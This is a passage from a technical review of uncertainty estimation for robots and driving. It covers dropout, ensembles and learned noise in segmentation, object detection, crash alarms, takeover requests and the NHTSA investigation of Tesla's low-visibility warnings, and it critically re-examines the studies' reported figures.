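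The researchers left a fifth of the activity classes out of training and tested whether softmax entropy was higher for them. Detection was near chance or worse, with an AUC of 0.35 on EGO4D and 0.42 and 0.49 on the other two datasets. On EGO4D the network's average confidence was 74% for new activities and 66% for familiar ones, probably because it assigned each new activity to a similar known one. When the researchers left out the rarest classes instead, the AUC rose to 0.67. They tested only softmax entropy here, so dropout or an ensemble might not fail as badly.

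The finding that scores are interchangeable applies to a single threshold on a single prediction. Gaus and colleagues say it may not hold when errors build up over a sequence of actions or when a robot adjusts its behaviour continuously. Both conditions applied to Kahn and colleagues' robots, whose speed depended directly on the size of each score.

### Agents that ask for help

A robot can also ask for advice when it is uncertain. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tried this with a software agent in FrozenLake, a simple game in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. They ran the agent's network 100 times with dropout, and if the total uncertainty exceeded a threshold, a language model chose the next move instead. The language model received a description of the nearby squares and the agent's suggested move.

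Asking for help brought essentially no benefit on maps of the size the agent had trained on. On 8 × 8 maps, the agent reached the goal in 79% of games alone and in at most 79% with help. Asking helped much more when agents trained on 8 × 8 maps were moved to smaller ones, where they almost never reached the goal alone. With help from the two largest language models, they succeeded in 95% of games on 4 × 4 maps and in 58% to 68% on 7 × 7 maps.

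But on the smaller maps the agent asked the language model for help at every step. The threshold never separated easy moves from hard ones, so the experiment doesn't show that dropout can identify when to ask. Monteiro and colleagues argue that the success comes from combining the two, because language models alone did badly on maps of the original sizes. A fairer test would let the language model make every move on the smaller maps, with the agent's suggestion but no uncertainty score, and it should give the same result. The team also tuned the thresholds automatically, so the agent may have asked constantly because its threshold was low, not because dropout detected an unfamiliar map.

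If the number of requests were limited, the score would have to trigger them selectively. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) limits requests during training, with a fixed budget for expert advice and a waiting period between requests. A budget allows uncertainty-based requests to be compared with the same number of random ones, a comparison that is missing for FrozenLake.

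## Uncertainty in segmentation and object detection for driving

An automated car's software has to recognise what is on the road before the car can slow down for it or steer around it. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Object detection draws a box around each object and labels it with a class.

If half of the dropout passes label a pixel "pedestrian" and the other half "cyclist", the pixel's class is uncertain. In object detection, a bounding box can be uncertain in its class or in its position. If the detector clearly recognises a cyclist but can't locate them precisely, the car should leave more room. If the detector can't tell a pedestrian from a signpost, the car should be ready for the object to move.

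### Where segmentation is uncertain

*Bayesian SegNet* (Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla, 2015) brought Monte Carlo dropout to segmentation. It measured each pixel's uncertainty as the variance of its class probabilities across forward passes, averaged over classes. Its road images came from CamVid, which has 367 training images and 233 test images of day and dusk scenes, labelled with 11 classes.

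| Pixels retained | Accuracy on retained pixels | Share of all errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | – |
| Most certain 90% | 89.5% | 29% |
| Most certain 50% | 98.5% | 94% |
| Most certain 10% | 99.7% | Over 99% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracies. The most uncertain tenth of the pixels contained almost three times as many errors as a random tenth would. Uncertainty ranked errors better here than dropout did on retinal or skin photographs.

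Many segmentation errors are easy to find and matter little. Kendall and colleagues found high uncertainty mainly along the borders between classes, on distant or partly hidden objects, and on objects that look alike, such as cyclists and pedestrians. Uncertainty was also higher for rare classes, such as signs and cyclists, than for road and sky. Pixel accuracy counts every wrong pixel equally, although a missed pedestrian affects driving and a kerb drawn two pixels too far left rarely does.

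Sampling contributed less to segmentation quality than the paper's abstract suggests. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together. In a small version of the network, training with dropout in the middle layers raised the mean IoU from 46.4% to 55.7%, even with dropout switched off at test time. Averaging 50 dropout passes raised it only to 55.8%. Sampling helped more on two existing networks, with gains of 1.8 and 3.2 points.

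### A loss that learns input noise

Kendall and Gal trained networks to predict the noise in each input as well as the answer. In depth estimation, the network gives each pixel $i$ a distance $\hat y_i$ and a second number $s_i$, the logarithm of the expected squared error. With $y_i$ for the true distance and $D$ for the number of pixels, the loss is

$$L=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[\tfrac12 e^{-s_i}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\tfrac12 s_i\right]$$

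The first term shrinks when the network predicts a large variance, and the second charges it for doing so. Suppose the distance is wrong by 2 metres. The loss is 2.0 if the network predicted a variance of 1, about 1.2 for a variance of 4, and about 1.5 for a variance of 16. The best choice is 4, the actual squared error. The network therefore learns where its errors tend to be large without anyone labelling pixels as uncertain. (For their experiments, Kendall and Gal used a version with absolute instead of squared errors.)

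For segmentation, the network predicts how much random noise to add to its raw class scores before the softmax. Sampling this noise takes only one pass through the network, because the software can draw many noisy scores from the same output. The predicted noise captures aleatoric uncertainty, and Kendall and Gal added dropout to capture epistemic uncertainty.

They then tested which of the two responds to unfamiliar data. The table shows averages over all test pixels. The segmentation and depth rows use different units, so only rows for the same task can be compared.

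| Task and training images | Test images | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, street scenes | Street scenes | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Segmentation, street scenes | Indoor scenes | 0.264 | 11.8 |
| Depth, outdoor scenes | Outdoor scenes | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth, outdoor scenes | Indoor scenes | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Depth, a quarter of the outdoor scenes | Outdoor scenes | 0.506 | 7.73 |

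Epistemic uncertainty rose on unfamiliar data in both depth estimation and segmentation, almost ninefold in segmentation. Aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled in segmentation, so Kendall and Gal's conclusion that it does not increase on unfamiliar data holds only for depth. Epistemic uncertainty is still clearly the more sensitive of the two.

The last row shows that the depth network trained on a quarter of the images was more uncertain about familiar scenes than the fully trained network was about indoor ones, so developers have to reset any uncertainty threshold whenever they retrain the network on more data. The change from streets to living rooms is also extreme, and a rise in average uncertainty doesn't show that the most uncertain pixels were the ones the network got wrong.

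Networks that modelled only one of the two kinds of uncertainty ranked pixels about equally well on familiar images, whichever kind they modelled. A car that stays on familiar roads may therefore gain little from running the network repeatedly on each image.

### Checking patches instead of pixels

Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, argued that a single uncertain pixel is of little use to the rest of the system. They divided Cityscapes street scenes into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. They counted a patch as accurate if more than half of its pixels were right, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeded a threshold, set at the mean uncertainty of the validation images. Their measure, PAvPU (patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty), is the share of patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. It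 applies the accuracy-versus-uncertainty score from the chest X-ray study to patches.

Concrete dropout in the table is the variant that learns its dropout rate. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Network and score | Inaccurate patches flagged as uncertain | Certain patches that are accurate | PAvPU | Share of all patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 70.7% | 95.3% | 0.656 | About 38% |
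| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 89.6% | 98.7% | 0.786 | About 29% |
| Concrete dropout, entropy | 91.4% | 99.1% | 0.803 | About 26% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 67.2% | 96.3% | 0.827 | About 20% |

The first two rows are good evidence that sampling helps. Dropout flagged fewer patches than the ordinary network but caught more of the inaccurate ones, so a different threshold alone can't explain its advantage.

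PAvPU is a poor guide for choosing an uncertainty score. Mutual information gets a higher PAvPU than entropy, although it missed a third of the inaccurate patches and entropy missed only a tenth. As with the chest X-rays, a network that never flagged anything would get an even higher PAvPU, roughly 0.9. For driving, the share of inaccurate patches flagged at a fixed number of alarms would be more useful.

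The figures in the last column are rough because the paper's results are slightly inconsistent. They imply that about 8% of patches were inaccurate with Concrete dropout. But an inaccurate patch has at least half its pixels wrong, and that network got only 3.5% of pixels wrong, so at most 7% of patches could be inaccurate. Perhaps the two measures treat unlabelled pixels differently.

### Why boxes are harder

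In segmentation, every dropout pass labels the same pixels, so software can compare each pixel's labels directly. In object detection, it must first match the boxes from different passes, and matching errors can inflate the measured uncertainty. Suppose two parked cars stand 3 metres apart, and each pass places each car correctly to within about 10 centimetres. If the matching step assigns the wrong car's box in one pass out of ten, the standard deviation of the position rises from 0.1 to about 0.9 metres, even though the detector located both cars accurately in every pass.

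Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) report in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that matching boxes across passes with a simple clustering method gave better uncertainty estimates than using the more elaborate Hungarian algorithm. Other detectors avoid the matching by using anchors, a dense grid of starting boxes that is the same in every pass, so the software can measure the spread of predictions at each anchor.

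Dozens of anchors may produce boxes for the same car. Detectors normally remove these duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest class score and deletes those that overlap it strongly. Methods that estimate uncertainty only after suppression therefore cannot use the deleted boxes to measure how closely the anchors' estimates of the car's edges matched.

A missed object is a more serious problem because it has no box to attach an uncertainty to. Repeated passes with dropout help if some of them detect the object. They can't help if dropout acts only in the last layers and the earlier layers have already discarded the object's location. Segmentation labels every pixel, so the network may still assign high uncertainty to the pixels of a pedestrian it misses.

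The review by Feng and colleagues also shows how little researchers agreed on what to measure. Of the 21 detectors in its summary table, 14 model only aleatoric uncertainty, so they don't sample weights. Ten papers report only average precision, which measures how well a detector finds and classifies objects and can improve even if the detector's uncertainty estimates remain useless.

### Vehicles seen by lidar

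Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, applied dropout to a network that detects vehicles from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The first part of the network proposes places where a vehicle might be, and the second classifies each proposal and draws a three-dimensional box. They ran the second part 40 times with dropout, and trained another output to predict the noise in the box's corners. They trained on 9,918 lidar frames and tested on 2,010.

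Epistemic uncertainty was lower for boxes that overlapped more with the true vehicle. It was often high for trucks and vans, which were rare in the training data, and for "ghost" detections, where no vehicle existed. Aleatoric uncertainty was only weakly related to accuracy but rose with distance (a correlation of 0.54, compared with −0.03 for epistemic uncertainty). This makes physical sense because fewer laser pulses hit a distant car. Aleatoric uncertainty was also higher for corners facing away from the sensor than for visible ones.

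Predicting the noise raised the detector's F1 score slightly, from 0.634 to 0.651 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while dropout alone lowered it to 0.625. The version with 40 passes processed 0.3 frames per second, which is far too slow for a moving car.

The lidar study supports using the two uncertainties for different purposes. Tracking software can use the predicted noise to decide how much weight to give each new position, and developers can use epistemic uncertainty to find vehicles missing from the training data. The study is weaker evidence for rejecting bad detections while driving, because Feng and colleagues report average uncertainties and scatter plots but no error rate at any threshold. Their dropout also can't recover a vehicle that the first part of the network failed to propose.

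### Combining duplicates instead of deleting them

Harakeh, Smart and Waslander (2019), in *BayesOD*, replaced non-maximum suppression with a step that merges overlapping boxes. For one coordinate of a box, let anchor $i$ predict position $\mu_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The merged position and variance are

$$\sigma^2=\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

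If three anchors place a car's left edge at pixels 100, 102 and 110 with variances of 4, 4 and 16, the merged edge is at pixel 102 with a variance of 1.8. Non-maximum suppression would keep only one of the three.

They measured how well uncertainty separates correct boxes from wrong ones. Their "uncertainty error" is the average of the share of correct boxes rejected and the share of wrong boxes accepted, at the threshold that minimizes it. It is 0% when uncertainty separates the boxes perfectly and 50% when uncertainty is uninformative. The table compares their method, which uses ten dropout passes, with a detector that predicts noise in a single pass and keeps standard non-maximum suppression. BDD and KITTI contain road scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs.

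| Training → test images | Single pass, box uncertainty | Single pass, class entropy | BayesOD, box uncertainty | BayesOD, class entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD → BDD | 44.2% | 28.5% | 34.4% | 24.9% |
| BDD → KITTI | 46.7% | 20.7% | 30.1% | 15.6% |
| COCO → COCO | 40.4% | 25.8% | 30.2% | 24.1% |
| COCO → Pascal VOC | 49.5% | 29.6% | 36.4% | 24.2% |

(The paper tests three more methods, but two of them have exactly the same uncertainty errors on BDD and KITTI, which looks like a copying mistake.)

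Merging made box uncertainty much more informative. On COCO, replacing merging with suppression raised the error from 30.2% to 43.2%. But on all four test sets, the single-pass detector's class entropy separated correct from incorrect boxes better than the merged box uncertainty did. Class probabilities therefore seem a better starting point for deciding whether to trust a detection, while box uncertainty is more useful for deciding how much room to leave around the object.

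Dropout contributed little. With merging but no dropout, the error for box uncertainty on COCO was 29.0%, slightly better than the full system's 30.2%. With dropout but no learned noise, it was 35.9%. Dropout reduced the error for class entropy from 25.6% to 24.1% but made the system about four times slower. Harakeh and colleagues conclude that dropout may be a poor way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in object detectors.

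This conflicts with the lidar study, in which epistemic uncertainty followed accuracy and learned noise did not. The merging formula may explain part of the difference. It treats the anchors as independent, so the variance shrinks with every additional anchor, even if the anchors disagree. If the third anchor in the example had placed the edge at pixel 150, the merged variance would still be 1.8. A real car probably attracts more anchors than a false detection, so the merged variance may be informative partly because it reflects the number of anchors. That would help to rank boxes, but the variance would be too small to use as a safety margin, because all the anchors rely on the same network and their errors tend to be similar.

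### Unfamiliar roads and objects

The review by Feng and colleagues lists dangers that should raise different kinds of uncertainty. Camera images are worse at night, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise. A motorised tricycle, common in Asian cities but extremely rare in Western Europe, should raise epistemic uncertainty in a detector whose training data contained none.

*Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* is the largest comparison of sampling methods for street scenes. It compares dropout with ensembles in segmentation and in depth completion, which fills the gaps between sparse depth measurements. The networks were trained only on computer-generated scenes and tested on real ones, and ensembles consistently did better than dropout. An earlier comparison of two object detectors, described in the review, also favoured ensembles. This agrees with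 most of the medical results under changed data, though ensembles failed in some of those too.

Training on simulated images makes for a demanding test, but simulated and real images differ in many ways at once. The road experiments described here also switched from one image collection to another, so they can't show how fog, rain or snow alone affects uncertainty. To isolate the effect of weather, researchers could film the same streets in clear and bad conditions and check whether the pixels the network gets wrong still rank as the most uncertain. A rise in average uncertainty wouldn't show this, since it could happen just because fog blurs the whole image, including the parts the network gets right.

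Unexpected objects are harder still, because a segmentation network has to assign every pixel to a class it knows. It labels a mattress on a motorway as road, car or another known class. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) tests for this failure. Such a benchmark needs its own measures because an unexpected object may cover very few pixels. Suppose an image has 2 million pixels and the mattress covers 2,500 of them. If the network flags every mattress pixel and 5% of the ordinary pixels, mostly along borders, the mattress makes up about 2.4% of the flagged area. Accuracy on the unflagged pixels would hardly change if the network flagged none of the mattress.

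Software therefore has to turn pixel scores into something a car can act on. *ValUES* (2024), a framework for validating uncertainty in segmentation, treats this step as a separate choice and compares methods such as scoring by patch or counting only pixels above a threshold. It also evaluates the detection of unfamiliar images separately from the detection of failures, on familiar and shifted data. This separation makes sense because unfamiliar fetal ultrasound images were often easy to classify, and unfamiliar streets may be too.

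Most of these results come from networks built between 2015 and 2020, so their absolute error rates are mainly of historical interest. Some newer detectors produce one box per object and don't need non-maximum suppression, but sampling their weights still requires matching boxes across passes.

### From perception to planning

In a self-driving car, the perception software usually passes its results to prediction and planning. McAllister and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) that each stage should also pass on how uncertain its results are. Otherwise, later stages treat uncertain results as certain.

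Suppose a car's perception system gives a dark shape a 90% probability of being a shadow and a 10% probability of being a pedestrian. If the system passes only the label "shadow" to the planner, the car drives ahead. The planner needs both probabilities to weigh the risk of a collision against needless braking. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, and braking would prevent the collision, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 0.1%. This only works if small probabilities are accurate, because a system that gave every shadow a 0.2% chance of being a pedestrian would make the car brake for all of them.

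Flagging uncertain regions is not enough to decide when a car should slow down. In Mukhoti and Gal's test, dropout with entropy marked more than a quarter of all patches as uncertain, so a car that slowed for every uncertain patch would drive slowly almost everywhere. The planner also needs the patch's location, such as the edge of a distant roof or the lane ahead, and the time until the car reaches it.

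Kendall and Gal open their paper with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They say in their conclusion that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted it. That is possible but untested. The network would have had to be uncertain about the trailer's pixels early enough to avoid the crash, and the planner would have had to respond to that uncertainty. In the Bayesian SegNet tests, sky was among the classes with the lowest uncertainty, but that average comes mostly from real sky, so it doesn't show how uncertain the network would have been about the trailer.

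None of these segmentation and detection studies measured a driving outcome such as collisions, braking or distance kept. Mukhoti and Gal leave the effect on driving decisions to future work. The closest evidence comes from the small robots whose speed or direction depended on predicted collisions, and from driving policies that estimate uncertainty in their own steering commands. Those policies differ in design from systems that flag uncertain perception outputs.

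A direct test could use a simulator and one fixed planner. The planner would receive the real uncertainty map in one condition and, in the other, a map with the same number of flags moved to random places at similar distances from the car. If the real map led to fewer collisions at the same average speed, the benefit would have to come from where the flags were, since both cars would be equally cautious.

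## Driving policies that ask a human to take over

An end-to-end driving policy is a single network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle or a path for the next few seconds, without separate perception and planning software. Its uncertainty is therefore about the driving command. Researchers have used this uncertainty to decide when a car should ask a human to take over.

The software requests a takeover if the commands from different dropout passes disagree too much. Averaging the commands can be dangerous, as Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. If there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, a network may give equal probability to steering left and steering right, and a car that follows the average drives straight into the obstacle. *Spatial Uncertainty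 Sampling for End-to-End Control* (2018) uses dropout estimates in an adjustable scheme that combines the network's control with the human's, so the handover can be partial.

### Warning time, false alarms and a safe fallback

An alarm has to leave enough time to react and brake. If a car travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle and brakes with deceleration $a$, the warning has to come at least

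$$t_{\text{react}}+\frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. At 30 mph, with firm but not emergency braking of 4 m/s², the second term is 1.7 seconds. That is enough warning for a car that brakes by itself. A driver who needs 4 seconds to look up and understand the scene would need 5.7 seconds of warning. At 75 mph, the two figures are 4.2 and 8.2 seconds. Most of the simulator studies test warnings one to five seconds ahead, which suits automatic braking better than a handover to a distracted driver.

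False alarms are easy to underestimate because researchers often report them per frame, and a car processes many frames. Suppose a camera captures 10 frames per second, or 36,000 per hour, and each false alarm lasts half a second.

| Share of safe frames flagged | Flagged frames per hour | Separate false alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 72 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 7.2 |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 0.7 |

If the car really needs help once every ten hours and the alarm catches 90% of these cases, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means that only about one alarm in 80 is justified. Drivers would probably learn to ignore it. For comparison, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) cites a 2018 claim by Comma AI, a maker of driver-assistance software, of one disengagement per hour. (A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving.)

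The car also needs a safe action in case nobody responds, usually slowing down and stopping. If nobody responds to a false alarm, the car brakes needlessly and could be hit from behind. This danger may be fairly small. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). However, that investigation did not concern uncertainty alarms, and a full stop on a motorway is more dangerous than a brief slowdown.

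### Uncertainty before simulated crashes

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018), Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal tested whether dropout uncertainty rises before a crash. They trained two versions of PilotNet, Nvidia's steering network, on 24,496 images from a driving simulator. One version predicted the steering angle as a number, and the other chose among 200 angles spaced a quarter of a degree apart. A desktop PC could run 128 dropout passes per image at the simulator's six frames per second.

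They first labelled 200 test images by hand, counting a predicted angle as safe if the car could follow it in a straight line for roughly three seconds without leaving the road. For the version that predicted a number, the variance across the passes separated safe from unsafe angles with an AUC of only 0.64. Mutual information, computed for the version that chose among angles, reached an AUC of 0.77.

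They then let the car drive until it crashed. With a threshold chosen for warnings three seconds ahead, mutual information flagged 73% of the moments before crashes and 28% of the moments followed by normal driving. At six frames per second, a 28% false-alarm rate would mean about 6,000 falsely flagged frames per hour. Even if each false alarm lasted five seconds, the driver would get about 200 per hour.

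The high false-alarm rate also weakens the paper's claim that uncertainty can predict crashes up to five seconds ahead. In the first five crashes, mutual information first passed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. But if it passes the threshold on more than a quarter of safe frames, it will often do so within a few seconds of safe driving too. The clearest peaks came 1.2 to 5.2 seconds before the crashes, and a driver can't recognise a peak until it has passed. The car drove at about 15 mph and still crashed up to once per lap, so the results may not apply to a competent policy at higher speed. Michelmore and colleagues call the results preliminary.

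### Alarms with a statistical guarantee

In the 2019 study, Michelmore and colleagues gave the car something to do when an alarm went off. For each image $o$, they measured how many of the sampled networks agreed with the chosen steering command $\pi(o)$:

$$\eta=P\big(|f^{w}(o)-\pi(o)|\le\epsilon\big)$$

where $f^w(o)$ is the command from a network with sampled weights $w$, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed difference. The system then responded in stages.

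| Agreement among sampled networks | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Brake safely and tell the operator to take over |
| From 0.6 to below 0.7 | Slow down and alert the operator |
| At least 0.7, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |

The researchers tested these alarms in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, with a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. In unfamiliar conditions, a network trained by variational inference drove safely in 90% of runs with the alarms and in none without them. In a familiar setting, it was safe in every run and never asked for a takeover. This result is much better than the first study's because the test measured what the car did and checked for needless requests. However, the researchers set the thresholds after watching how uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle, so the experiment shows that alarms tuned to a scene can work there, but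 it doesn't show whether the same thresholds would work on other roads.

The statistical guarantee concerns how precisely a set of simulated runs measures safety. To estimate the probability of a safe run to within $\theta$, with a probability of at most $\gamma$ of being further off, one needs

$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

runs. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 runs, and for 1 point it is 18,445. If all 738 runs are safe, the guarantee still allows a crash probability of up to 5% per run, which would be intolerable on real roads.

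It also assumes that the researchers can run the simulator as often as they like and that the simulated conditions match those the car will meet. A roundabout test shows how much the second assumption matters. The dropout network had an estimated safety of 0.87 before the researchers included rain and 0.58 afterwards. Both figures could be accurate for the conditions they cover, but the first alone would have badly misled a buyer. Across all weather conditions, the variational network reached 0.91. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough, reached only 0.77. Its wide spread helped in detecting obstacles but made the car leave its lane more often.

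The same formula applies to the agreement score on the road, where each "run" is a pass through a network with newly sampled weights. With the earlier study's 128 passes, the formula guarantees the score only to within 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 gap between the two alarm levels. More passes would reduce the 0.12 margin but wouldn't reveal errors that all the sampled networks share.

### Planning for unfamiliar roads

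In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues used uncertainty both to choose a path and to decide when to ask for help. They trained an ensemble of networks on demonstrations of expert driving. Each network $k$ scores a possible path $y$ by the log-probability $\log q_k(y\mid x)$ that an expert would follow it in scene $x$. The variance of these scores across the ensemble measures how unfamiliar the scene is.

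Suppose three networks score a swerve at −1, −1 and −10, and all three score a slow turn at −5. The swerve has the better average, at −4, but one network gives it an extremely low probability. A cautious planner compares the worst scores, −10 and −5, and takes the slow turn. Filos and colleagues tested both the average and worst-score rules in CARLA on kinds of road that were missing from the training town. The table shows the share of trips completed without an accident or traffic violation.

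| Unfamiliar scene | Single network | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at unusual angles | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Busy town | 47% | 65% | 63% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |

The ensemble beat the single network in all four settings, but neither rule was clearly better. An ensemble planner that relied on the most optimistic network completed only 6% of the roundabout trips, so having several networks isn't enough if the planner ignores their disagreement.

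To test detection, the researchers collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before each one. They found that the ensemble's variance was useful for anticipating crashes but the single network's own score for its path was not. Their main measure of detection is the correlation between uncertainty and driving errors, which doesn't measure how many false alarms a driver would get.

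Detecting an unfamiliar scene often wasn't enough to get through it. In some of the paper's cases, the ensemble was uncertain but still chose a bad path, and even the more cautious planner failed on 58% of roundabout trips. The researchers therefore added a rule to ask an expert to drive when the variance exceeds a threshold, and they trained the networks on the expert's driving. In the hardest scenes, success rose with the number of demonstrations.

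The expert in these tests was CARLA's built-in autopilot, which can take over immediately, whereas a human driver would need several seconds. The researchers set the threshold to keep missed detections at a chosen level, but this does not limit the number of false alarms. They acknowledge that a network updated during driving may forget what it learned earlier and may need many demonstrations.

### Dropout, ensembles and image reconstruction

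An alarm can work without access to the driving network's internals. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained only on images from normal driving, so it reconstructs similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, and a high reconstruction error can trigger the alarm. The researchers fitted a statistical distribution to the errors in normal driving and set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of those errors would exceed it.

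The SelfOracle tests used three steering networks, which drove through rain, snow, fog and darkness in the simulator from the 2018 crash study. The main result was that SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. That rate is per window of about three seconds, which amounts to roughly 12 false alarms per hour.

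For one of the steering networks, a version of SelfOracle predicted 76% of failures at a threshold that flagged 4.2% of normal windows, about 50 per hour. A stricter threshold flagged only 0.3% of normal windows, between three and four per hour, but predicted only 55% of failures. At both thresholds, most alarms in bad weather were not followed by a failure. Some of these alarms might still be sensible, since a driver may want to take over in heavy snow even if the car would have stayed on the road.

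Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared this approach with dropout and deep ensembles in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They used recordings from the same simulator, which contained 265 failures at about 30 mph. Some failures happened in severe or mild bad weather, and others in sunshine with deliberately faulty steering networks. The first two columns of results average over all three settings and over warnings one to three seconds before a failure.

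| Alarm | Failures predicted | Alarms followed by a failure | Failures predicted 3 seconds ahead | Alarms followed by a failure, severe weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 83% | 22% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 84% | 42% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 84% | 100% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 64% | 72% |

Dropout predicted almost as many failures as the ensembles, but with far more false alarms. For every 100 correct alarms, it raised about 170 false ones, while the ensemble of five raised about 28. The ensemble was also faster, at 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 13.6 for dropout. Grewal and colleagues reported each method at the threshold that suited it best on these recordings, so all the results are somewhat optimistic. The ensembles' stricter threshold doesn't explain dropout's weaker results, because dropout did worse when its own threshold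 was stricter.

The abstract's claim that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms" is too strong. In severe weather, more than half of the alarms from the ensemble of five were false. Even the ensemble of 50 raised some false alarms in milder weather when it had to warn three seconds before a failure.

The share of correct alarms also depends on how often the car fails. If failures were 1,000 times rarer and the rate of false alarms stayed the same, only about 0.4% of the alarms from the ensemble of five would be correct, instead of 78%. For real driving, the number of false alarms per hour on ordinary roads would be more informative.

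The sunny-weather test is harder to interpret because the uncertainty scores seem to come from newly trained, healthy networks that processed recordings of the faulty networks' drives. A healthy network may become uncertain because a drifting car produces unusual views of the road. That would make it a useful independent monitor, but it wouldn't show that a faulty network is uncertain about its own mistakes. Michelmore and colleagues had warned that estimates based on another network's driving may be inaccurate, since each steering command changes what the camera records next.

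### Learning from failures

Researchers can also train a separate network to predict failures, much as learned deferral trains a rule on past errors. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) does this and measures how many failures a human could prevent with a given share of manual driving time. It compares the predictor with an uncertainty-based alarm and with one that goes off at regular intervals, a control similar to random referral. The paper concludes that failures are easier to predict than correct driving decisions. But the predictor learns the weaknesses of a particular policy, so developers would probably have to retrain it after each major update to that policy.

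The networks in the crash and alarm studies from 2018, 2019 and 2024 are mostly small steering models based on Nvidia designs from 2016 and 2017, so their error rates are a poor guide to current driving software. More recently, *DRARL* (2025) uses takeovers to improve a policy afterwards. It attributes a disengagement to a period of behaviour that the policy had rarely encountered before. It identifies such periods from the driving situation rather than the network's uncertainty, partly so that the method can work with any policy.

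### Takeovers on public roads

Road-test records divide disengagements into two kinds, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. In a passive disengagement, the car detects a fault or a dangerous situation and hands over control. In an active one, the car detects no problem but the human takes over. Active disengagements therefore include the cases where an uncertainty alarm might have helped but none came.

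Takeovers started by the test driver seem to have been more common than those started by the car. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis in which test drivers started 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. Most of these takeovers were probably unnecessary. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that about one in five manual takeovers prevented a collision.

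If both figures applied to the same cars, about 16 of every 100 disengagements would involve a human preventing a collision without a request from the car. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different datasets and some drivers may have acted before an alarm was due. Drivers also differ in how readily they take over, and busy streets cause more disengagements than motorways. A fall in disengagements can therefore mean better software, easier routes or more trusting drivers.

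### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

The most prominent current case concerns a warning system in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system already used by the public that requires the driver to pay attention and intervene if necessary. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and added software that should detect when the cameras can't see well enough. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 and escalated it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can seek a recall. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that the agency had linked nine incidents to the problem, including a fatal crash, and was examining six more.

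The system allegedly failed mainly by giving drivers too little warning. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect conditions such as glare or dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In many of them, it had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine incidents.

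Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's concern that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. Even complete crash reports would not be enough to calculate a detection rate, because they would leave out drives on which the alert came in time.

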